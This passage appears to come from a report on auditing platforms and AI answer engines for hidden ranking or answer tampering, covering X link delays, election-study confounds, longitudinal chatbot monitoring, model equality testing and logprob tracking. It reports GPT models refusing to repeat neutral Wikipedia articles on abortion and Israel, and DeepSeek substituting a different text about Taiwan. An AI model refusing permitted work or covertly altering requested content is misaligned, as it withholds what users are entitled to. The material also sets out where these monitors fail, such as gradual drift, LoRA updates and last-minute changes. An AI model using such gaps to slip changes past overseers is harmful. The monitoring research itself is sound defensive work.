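X removed the delay on news sites that afternoon and confirmed the removal to Reuters without explaining it. The next day, links to Substack, Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Threads still had delays of three to five seconds, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A month later, *Twitter Is Still Throttling Competitors' Links* (2023), by the investigative newsroom The Markup, reported the newsroom's own tests, in which links to X's competitors took more than 60 times as long as the average for other sites. Testers would have missed these remaining delays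 if they had stopped when X announced the removal.

The delay was unusually easy to detect because the tester could measure it in seconds, repeat the test as often as needed and compare the result with sites that should have behaved the same way. With a gap that large, a few dozen timings would leave no real doubt that X treated the sites differently. The timings do not show who ordered the delay or why, but Musk had criticised or competed with the targeted sites, which makes an accident hard to believe.

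### A sudden rise in engagement with Musk's posts

Changes to the ranking of posts on X are harder to isolate. In 2024 two researchers in Australia, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, looked for signs that X had begun to favour Musk's account before the US presidential election. According to their abstract, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, they compared Musk with a group of other prominent users, and Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. They found a structural break around 13 July 2024, when engagement jumped.

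A structural break test splits a series of measurements, such as daily views, at each possible date and fits one pattern before the split and another after. It then picks the date that leaves the least variation unexplained. Testing many dates requires a stricter threshold for significance, as does checking many topics. Even a very clear break doesn't show what caused the change.

As Graham and Andrejevic recount, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Both events would have brought readers to X, and to Musk in particular, even if the ranking had not changed. Comparing Musk's account with others only partly solves this problem. If views of his posts doubled while those of other accounts rose by 30%, the comparison would remove whatever affected everyone equally, but the remaining gap could come from a boost for Musk or from greater interest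 in him after the endorsement. The sample was also small. Hindsight Is 365, a student project, describes it as a handful of prominent commentators from each party. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly called the findings preliminary, and they justify little more than asking X for its records.

Another design comes closer to measuring the ranking itself. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 test accounts to collect more than nine million timeline posts from X over six weeks. About half the posts in a user's timeline come from accounts the user does not follow, so X's choices strongly affect what users see. Researchers who control the accounts can hold the reader constant, which they cannot do using counts of views and likes. X's recommendations still depend partly on popularity, so public interest can also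 affect the result. Graham and Andrejevic also complained that X had become less open to researchers, who have since gained some legal rights to platform data in the EU.

### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

A ranking change can also mislead researchers who are studying something else. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. They assigned some consenting users to a reverse-chronological feed and compared them with users who kept Facebook's normal algorithm. Meta's cooperation let them run a randomised experiment on the live platform, which outsiders can almost never do.

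But the normal algorithm changed during the experiment. A news release from University College Dublin describes 63 "break glass" measures that Meta introduced from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so if the measures began on 1 November and lasted until it ended, they covered 53 of its 91 days. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) noted that the published study had not accounted for them. They estimated that the changed algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. Facebook went back to its earlier practice in March 2021.

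A cut of that size can reverse a comparison. Suppose the ordinary algorithm shows ten untrustworthy items for every nine in a chronological feed. A 24% cut reduces the ten to 7.6, which makes the algorithm look safer than the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues warned that readers may have drawn that conclusion about Facebook's algorithm in general, although the study had measured an emergency version of it. Their correction appeared nearly four years after the changes and drew on material published by a congressional committee.

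Meta's purpose may have been entirely defensible, but testers face the same problem either way. A reference engine can change during a test, so a gap that opens in November between it and the suspected engine may come from the reference engine. Saving dated answers from both engines shows which one changed.

### Can biased rankings change votes?

The best-known experiments on how much a hidden ranking change could matter in an election are those of the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which is described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters*. Different groups saw results in an order that favoured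 one candidate, the other or neither, and the researchers then measured how participants' preferences had changed. All five experiments were double-blind, meaning that neither participants nor the staff dealing with them knew who was in which group.

The biased order shifted preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. These percentages are relative, so a 20% shift raises a candidate's support among undecided voters from, say, 50 in 100 to 60 in 100. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

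Epstein and Robertson estimated the margin of victory that a biased engine could overturn. Among 100 voters, for example, 90 might use the internet, and nine of those might be undecided and evenly split. Raising one side's share of the nine by 20% changes the split from 4.5 against 4.5 to 5.4 against 3.6, a lead of 1.8 votes in 100. Three assumptions push this estimate up: every undecided voter uses the biased engine to research the election, the effect lasts until polling day, and no campaign or newspaper counteracts it.

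Epstein and Robertson (2016) repeated their experiment around a British election in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, and also tested ways of suppressing the effect. A replication by the original team is weaker evidence than one by a team with no stake in the result. The study of AI summaries by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, found that a one-sided selection of true information modestly shifted attitudes, which offers some independent support for the general idea.

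Epstein's claims about manipulated rankings changing real elections go far beyond the experiments. In an article for ProMarket, he wrote that tests with more than 10,000 people from 39 countries suggest Google has probably been deciding upwards of a quarter of the world's national elections. He also attached the 2015 paper to *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. But the experiments show how people are affected when an experimenter biases a ranking, and they don't show how Google ranked candidates.

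To show that Google had biased its rankings towards a candidate, investigators would need saved results from many real users before an election, ratings of each page by people who could not see its position, and a defensible idea of what an unbiased order looks like. If newspapers have published more favourable articles about one candidate than another, an unbiased engine may also show more of them. Investigators in the shopping case could avoid this difficulty because they had found a rule that Google applied to its rivals but not to itself. Epstein identifies no comparable rule for candidates, and a narrow election result shows only that a biased ranking could have affected the outcome.

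### From ranked lists to written answers

A tester can compare two ranked lists item by item. If a site falls from third place to ninth, anyone can check it, and a program can repeat the check for thousands of searches. Exact comparison also let Google use planted queries to show that Bing was copying its results. Written answers have no ranked positions to compare. Most differences between two answers are chance variation in wording, so it is hard to notice tampering that may consist of a single missing sentence.

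Two answers about fluoride in drinking water might both say that it reduces tooth decay and that very high doses can cause harm. The first adds that the town's water contains far less than a harmful dose, while the second leaves that out and spends four sentences on the harm. Every statement in both answers is true. A tester can measure part of the difference by listing in advance the facts a full answer should contain, then recording which of them appear in each answer, in what order and at what length. The tester might then find, for example, that the number of answers mentioning the dose has fallen from 95 in 100 to 20. Tone and emphasis are harder to score because they need human raters or another language model, and either may be biased.

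The web pages an answer cites are closer to a ranked list than its text is. Recording them each week could reveal that a provider had begun to exclude a newspaper, much as the Sistrix index showed price comparison sites falling in search rankings. This method would not detect an instruction to summarise the same pages differently.

Businesses also watch their own search rankings. The Raffs checked theirs daily because their income depended on them. A shop or newspaper that an answer engine stops recommending may likewise see its visitors disappear. But if an engine starts to neglect one side's arguments in a referendum, that side has no visitor count that would fall, so campaigners or researchers would have to collect the engine's answers deliberately to detect the change.

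The legal route is also narrower. PPC Land notes that the Commission's 2026 decision leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that put AI-written answers into Google Search. The Commission says its discussions with Google about them are continuing. Even if it extends the ban to these features, the ban protects competing services, and a provider that slanted its answers on fluoride would not be favouring its own products.

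A test that compares how a company treats itself with how it treats others is easier to adapt to AI answer engines. The European Commission could see that Google had exempted its own shopping service from demotion without knowing the ideal order of shopping sites. Similarly, a tester can ask Grok for the strongest criticisms of Elon Musk, and then of the heads of several other technology companies in the same words, without knowing the ideal answer about Musk. Musk's record differs from theirs, so a difference between the answers on one occasion proves little. A sudden change in the answers about Musk alone, with no news to account for it, would be much harder to explain innocently.

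## Asking one engine the same questions over time

Longitudinal monitoring means asking an engine a fixed set of questions on a schedule, storing every answer, and testing whether later answers differ from earlier ones by more than chance. Anyone who can send questions and read replies can do it.

The tester should keep the wording, language and settings the same and ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier exchanges can't affect the reply. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends asking each question 15 to 25 times, which is enough only for a rough figure. If 70% of an engine's answers favour keeping fluoride in drinking water, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about ten points. The tester should store the full text of each answer as well as any score, because the tester may only learn later what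 to look for, such as a newspaper the engine has stopped citing.

### The 2024 election study

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models 573 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They asked each question in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, puts the total at more than 16 million answers.

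The researchers sorted the questions by whether the answers ought to change. They called 158 endogenous, meaning that events during the campaign should not affect the answer. These asked, for example, when the election would take place, or what the debate about healthcare had been before 2024. The other 415 were exogenous, meaning that the answer could reasonably change with the news, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy. Another 32 control questions, unrelated to the election, covered arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. Eight of the models had no web access, so news could not reach them. If one of those eight changes its answers about candidates but not about arithmetic, the cause is probably related to how it handles the election.

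To compare so many answers, the researchers used a separate program to turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then measured how far each day's answer lay from the average of the same model's answers to the same question. Most of these distances fluctuated over time, and some jumped to a new level and stayed there. GPT-4o's distances jumped on 2 October, when OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" to a newer version of the model. Cen and colleagues could not explain the jumps on 3 and 24 September.

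The jump on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in prediction and exit-poll questions but absent from some other categories, such as election procedure. Two competing companies are unlikely to have made the same undisclosed change on the same day. A change in the researchers' own software would be a simpler explanation, although they do not suggest it themselves. They started querying a different Perplexity model around that date.

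On 24 September the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web access changed its answers to exogenous questions but not noticeably to endogenous ones, even though Cen and colleagues were requesting a fixed, dated version of the model. They describe the changes as mild but persistent across questions. On 23 September, for example, the model predicted that exit polls would give Kamala Harris "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, in the same passage, it referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A careful tamperer might make this kind of change, but a harmless adjustment could also produce it.

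Some of the variation came from the method. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each fragment of text, to zero, but the answers still fluctuated from day to day. To save money, they cut answers off after 128 fragments. A mid-October jump in the results for the web-connected GPT-4o may only reflect an increase in unfinished answers.

The study used developer interfaces because chatbots at the time limited how many questions a user could send and adapted to past conversations, so the team would have needed new accounts every day. The study would therefore have missed any change to the system prompt of the consumer version of ChatGPT. The project cost $33,482, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models it was testing.

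### Refusals about Israel and abortion

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that counts refusals. About every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics. The researchers chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone. They use the same version of each article every time, so a change in refusals must come from the model or from chance.

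Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These percentages are based on very few articles. GPT-5's 20% came from two refused articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the system sent each article only once per round.

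The researchers therefore sent several articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control article. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal. One query per round can evidently miss an article that the model usually refuses. The repeats leave little doubt that GPT-4.1 was refusing the abortion articles in September, but they are weaker evidence that refusals had increased, because nobody had run 100 repeats in August. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

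Dai and colleagues were more cautious about the cause, writing that they could only speculate about a policy change and that random variation or other updates might be responsible. At the time, the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, which passed on 3 September, and the war in Gaza was in the news. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter did not become stricter about Israel, which counts against a company-wide policy. Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, later wrote with Engler that such data "cannot prove a definitive causal link", and that GPT-5's abortion refusals had returned to their earlier level within a week. With 421 topics under watch, some are also likely to be in the news whenever a refusal rate happens to jump.

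Counting refusals misses less obvious changes, such as when an engine answers with something other than what was requested. In one test, when asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

Dai and colleagues estimated that checking DeepSeek and the two GPT models weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees. Repeating every query 15 to 25 times would raise that to roughly $170,000 to $360,000.

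### A test for changed answers

Both projects found their jumps mainly by looking at graphs. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, proposed a formal test. They adapted it from a method by Levin and colleagues for finding out whether a chatbot is using a copied system prompt. It works as follows:

1. Choose a sensitive topic and write a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis.
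2. Ask each question several times and keep the answers as the baseline. Later, ask each question the same number of times again.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding, and average the embeddings in each batch. This gives two average vectors, u and v.
4. Compute their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
5. Run a permutation test. For each question, mix the old and new answers together, deal them at random into two new batches, and compute the similarity again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. If it is below 5%, report a change.

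The last step works because, if the engine has not changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real division should look like any random one. The number of answers limits how strong the result can be. Three old and three new answers to a single question can be divided in 20 ways. Even if the real division gives the lowest similarity, swapping its "before" and "after" groups gives the same similarity, so the p-value can't fall below 2 in 20, or 10%. With five old and five new answers, there are 252 divisions, and the minimum drops to 0.8%.

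Kröger and Barkett tried the test on simulated tampering. They gave a model a neutral system prompt for the first batch of answers and, in most cases, a biased one for the second. In the rest, they kept the neutral prompt for both batches to measure how often the test raised a false alarm.

| Biased prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
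| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test caught 444 of 454 changes and raised five false alarms in 196 unaltered cases. The most impressive results involved the conspiracy prompts, which told the model to let sympathy for a theory, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, influence its answers without stating it. The questions did not mention the theories and covered general topics such as inequality and education.

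The Grok 4 result is limited because all 37 detections involve the same rewritten prompt, which openly told the model to favour Judeo-Christian ethics and limited government. All the biased prompts also gave the model a general outlook, which can affect its answers on many subjects. An instruction that applied only to fluoride would not change answers about education, so the tester would have to ask about fluoride to detect it. Kröger and Barkett did not try retraining a model or altering its search results.

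The test also reacts to changes that don't matter. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. Kröger and Barkett simulated the change immediately, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often the test would raise an alarm over ordinary variation from week to week.

### Three unannounced changes in consumer chatbots

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured that variation through the chat interfaces ordinary people use. Twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to judge 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. They scored each action from −5 to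 +5 for its long-term effect on the country.

Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev thinks this extra difference arose mostly because he shuffled the list of actions each day but kept the same order for both runs within a day. A tester who judged chance variation only from same-day repeats would mistake it for drift. To prevent such mistakes, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which the tester takes two samples from an unchanged model and checks that the method finds no difference. For a public engine, the tester would have to collect both samples in the same way as the real ones, on different days, during a period when nothing appears to have changed.

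Vasilyev found three changes in the services, and users could have seen little or nothing of them:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. In the middle of this period it reported January again for one day, and its answers went back to normal for that day.
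- On 27 September Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, the disappearance of another. Comments on presidential actions became nearly three times as long, and the average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5.
- On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral at both effort levels. Scores of zero, normally at most 2.5% of the total, rose to 8% at one level and 14% at the other. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt showed no change, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

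He tested these differences by shuffling whole days instead of single answers, because answers from the same day are not independent. For Sonnet, he compared the six unusual days with all 475,020 ways of picking six days out of 29. He had found the Opus days by looking at the data, so a test on those days would have exaggerated the evidence. Instead, he compared all the days before Opus 5.5 was released with all the days after, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

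Nothing about these changes suggests tampering, but they show that a provider can alter a popular chatbot's political judgments for a few days with no obvious way for users to notice. A monitor that ran once every 14 days would have had only a 36% chance of running on one of the five Opus days.

### The cost of testing a hundred topics a day

A public monitor would have to cover many topics, because nobody knows which one a tamperer will choose. Testing 100 topics a day at the 5% threshold gives about five false alarms a day from an untouched engine, or more than 1,800 a year.

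The earlier example of 20 topics a week used the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests a day, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05% per test. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at about 5% over a year of 36,500 tests requires a threshold of about 0.00014% per test.

The drawback is lower sensitivity. Suppose an engine has been favouring fluoride in 70% of its answers, and a tamperer reduces that to 60%. The table shows how likely a tester is to notice the change with 350 answers from before it and 350 from after, and how many answers from each period the tester would need for an 80% chance of noticing.

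| Threshold for each test | False alarms from 100 untouched topics | Chance of detection with 350 answers | Answers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 a day | 80% | 350 |
| 0.05% | 1 every 20 days | 24% | 840 |
| 0.00014% | 1 every 20 years | 2% | 1,450 |

If the change lasts, the tester can make up most of the loss by waiting. Collecting 350 answers a day for three days gives 1,050, more than the 840 the middle row requires, provided the baseline is equally large. Waiting does not help against a tamperer who acts only on the last day before a vote.

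A tester can also screen every topic at a 5% threshold, then retest only those that raise an alarm, using fresh answers and a 1% threshold. This produces one false alarm every 20 days, the same as the middle row, but requires about 530 extra answers for each of roughly five topics a day instead of 490 extra for each of the 100. Both tests have to detect a real change, and if each has an 80% chance of doing so, the combined chance is 64%. The retest also needs its own part of the baseline, because any fluke in the old answers would affect both tests if they shared them.

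### Changes that monitoring can miss

Once an engine's old version is withdrawn, a monitor can compare it with the new one only if someone saved its answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 4.3 in July 2026 with Grok 3 in February, and finds that the two differed in which users they gave a political opinion to. The comparison relied on conversations the author had saved in February, because nobody could query Grok 3 by the time of writing.

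A gradual change can stay below the alarm threshold at every step. Suppose support for fluoride in an engine's answers falls by one percentage point a week. A tester who compares each week's 350 answers with the previous week's has about a 6% chance of an alarm, barely above the 5% chance if nothing had changed. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline from before the change would reveal the total drop, which reaches ten points after ten weeks. But a comparison across several months will often find drift even without tampering, because innocent changes also add up. *Changing Tunes* tracked answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to 200 political questions for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged.

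Even a large change may not show in the mode the tester uses. Kaplan trained small models on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers hardly differed from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Many answer engines offer both modes, so a monitor should test both. It also should not assume that its new, anonymous account gets the same answers as real users.

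An engine that was skewed from launch shows no change. To detect this skew, the tester needs a standard from outside the engine's history, such as the answers of rival engines.

### Finding out which way the answers moved

The permutation test also doesn't show the direction of a change. Average embeddings can move apart because the answers have become more hostile to fluoride, more favourable to it, or just shorter. Somebody has to read the answers and score their slant to find out which.

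*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade answers) score each answer from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing). The judge also gets one left-wing and one right-wing sample answer to mark the ends of the scale. If the average score on a topic rises from 3.0 to 3.4 after a suspected change, the answers have moved to the right. For fluoride, the two samples could be leaflets from the campaigns for and against it.

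*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that human raters had difficulty scoring individual answers for bias consistently. AI judges are faster and cheaper, but they also disagree about single answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three AI judges sorted nearly 23,000 answers into against, neutral and in favour, and each pair of judges agreed on 61 to 72% of them. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three AI judges with that of three volunteers on 100 answers, taken from the condition where the AI judges agreed least. The correlation was 0.626, so the AI judges' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' scores.

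Errors of this kind matter less for averages than for single answers, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of answers. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model's variability rather than from the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. A constant bias also cancels out when scores are compared over time. If a judge places every answer half a point too far left, it will score a move from 3.0 to 3.4 as a move from 2.5 to 2.9, which is still a difference of 0.4.

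This no longer works if the bias changes between the two measurements. The company that provides the judge may update it, which can shift the scores even if the engine hasn't changed. The engine's style may also change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises evidence that AI judges favour longer answers and are swayed by rich formatting and fake references. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that judges favour text they generated themselves, and that a judge can be highly consistent without agreeing with people. Most of this research concerns ratings of quality, but the same features could distort ratings of slant. For example, when Mistral's comments became three times as long, a judge sensitive to length might have scored them differently even if the opinions had stayed the same.

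A tester can guard against much of this by giving all the stored answers, old and new, to one fixed judge in a single session, in random order and without dates. As further precautions, *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude as the judge because it tested no Anthropic models, had a second judge from another company rescore every pair of answers, and compared the main judge's scores with human ones. The researchers also hid the countries' names in some answers to see whether the judges were biased for or against particular countries, and hiding them made little difference.

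The number of answers a tester needs depends on how widely an engine's scores vary. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 role-played scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude's scores had a standard deviation of about 13, and Grok's about 31. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 16/d², detecting an eight-point shift would take about 40 scenarios in each round of testing for Claude and nearly 240 for Grok. Those figures assume new scenarios in each round. Reusing the same ones lets the tester compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same scenario, which removes the differences between scenarios and usually reduces the number needed.

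Averaging over too many topics can hide a skew. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven aspects of a model's behaviour but no change in the overall score. If a tamperer changes only the answers about fluoride, an engine's average slant over 100 topics will barely change, so the tester has to score each topic separately and use the stricter thresholds that running many tests requires.

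## Statistical tests for a changed model

Retraining a model on one subject usually changes how it writes about others too, because the process adjusts most of its weights. A tester can therefore look for a changed model without guessing which topic a tamperer has chosen. The tester sends prompts, which may be unrelated to politics, and compares the wording of the replies, or the probabilities the model assigns to words, with a baseline. Researchers designed most of these tests for software developers who pay for access to a named model and suspect the company of supplying a cheaper one. The tests don't show slant, as topic-based monitoring can, but some of them can detect very small changes for a few dollars a year or less.

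### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the task as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference and to the suspected service, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the suspected service. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt in the test.

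Counting how often each complete answer appears would be hopeless, because even one unchanged model rarely writes the same 50 fragments twice. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same fragment. They call this similarity k. If p and p′ are two answers from the reference, and q and q′ are two from the suspected service, the distance between the two is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

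MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

E is the average over many pairs of answers. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 22, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance of 12 or more.

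In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected ten answers to each. At the 5% threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4% against hidden watermarks in the text and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. It also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages, which supports the idea that unrelated prompts can reveal retraining.

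In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than $1. Perplexity, which also runs an answer engine, failed every test of its Llama service. One of its endpoints was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's settings made the output less varied, and they show no sign of slant. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is one of its co-founders.

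Comparing answers position by position makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged one service in 100% of trials because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

### Logprob tracking

Some developer interfaces return the model's chosen fragment along with log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for that fragment. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use logprobs to test whether a model has changed, with a prompt as short as the letter "x" and a reply of one fragment.

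Logprobs fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because the provider's computers process other people's requests alongside the tester's and may send successive requests to different hardware. The tester therefore repeats the request N times in each period and averages the logprob of each candidate. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest logprob on that list. The test statistic is the average gap between the old and new averages:

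S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

In this formula, n is the number of different candidates and āᵢ is the average logprob of candidate i. A small invented example has three candidates and five requests in each period:

| First word | Old average (probability) | New average (probability) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.51 (60%) | −0.58 (56%) | 0.07 |
| "The" | −1.20 (30%) | −1.11 (33%) | 0.09 |
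| "This" | −2.81 (6%) | −2.66 (7%) | 0.15 |

S is (0.07 + 0.09 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.10. If individual readings stay within 0.02 of these averages, no old reading overlaps with a new one. Only the real split of the ten replies into old and new, and the same split with the labels swapped, then give a value as high as 0.10. The permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 0.8%, the lowest possible with five old and five new replies, and the tester reports a change. Someone who could see only the chosen words would need about 2,400 replies from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that "It" had dropped from 60% to 56%.

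Chauvin and colleagues measured accuracy with a benchmark they built called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. Some versions barely differ from the original. They applied the benchmark to five models and compared their test with model equality testing and with a method that tracks scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a test gives a higher value to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

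| Test | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall accuracy figures alone do not establish that logprob tracking beats the algebra questions. The advantage of logprob tracking is clearer for the smallest changes. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using one conversation. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one in 1,000 weights, while model equality testing required the deletion of half.

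Logprob tracking was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional numbers. LoRA takes little compute, so a tamperer might well choose it. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and matching that one step took 256 LoRA steps. However, Chauvin and colleagues used a very low learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher when they trained two models with LoRA on 500 examples, and their own test detected the changes within the first pass through the data. A LoRA update too small to detect may also be too small to slant many answers, but neither team measured slant.

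Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. One of the suspected changes involved xAI's Grok 4, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

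These figures probably leave out many smaller changes, because the live monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the worked example had an S of only 0.10 and would not have counted, so the absence of alarms at OpenAI does not rule out a subtle adjustment.

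### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works without logprobs or a reference copy. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny computing errors decide between them, and the first token varies. Even a slight change to the model's weights can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

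To find these prompts, the tester sends many random one-fragment prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first word. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check. An unchanged model that chooses evenly between two words will give the same word all three times in a quarter of checks. One prompt alone would therefore raise many false alarms, but all five would do this together only once in 1,024 checks.

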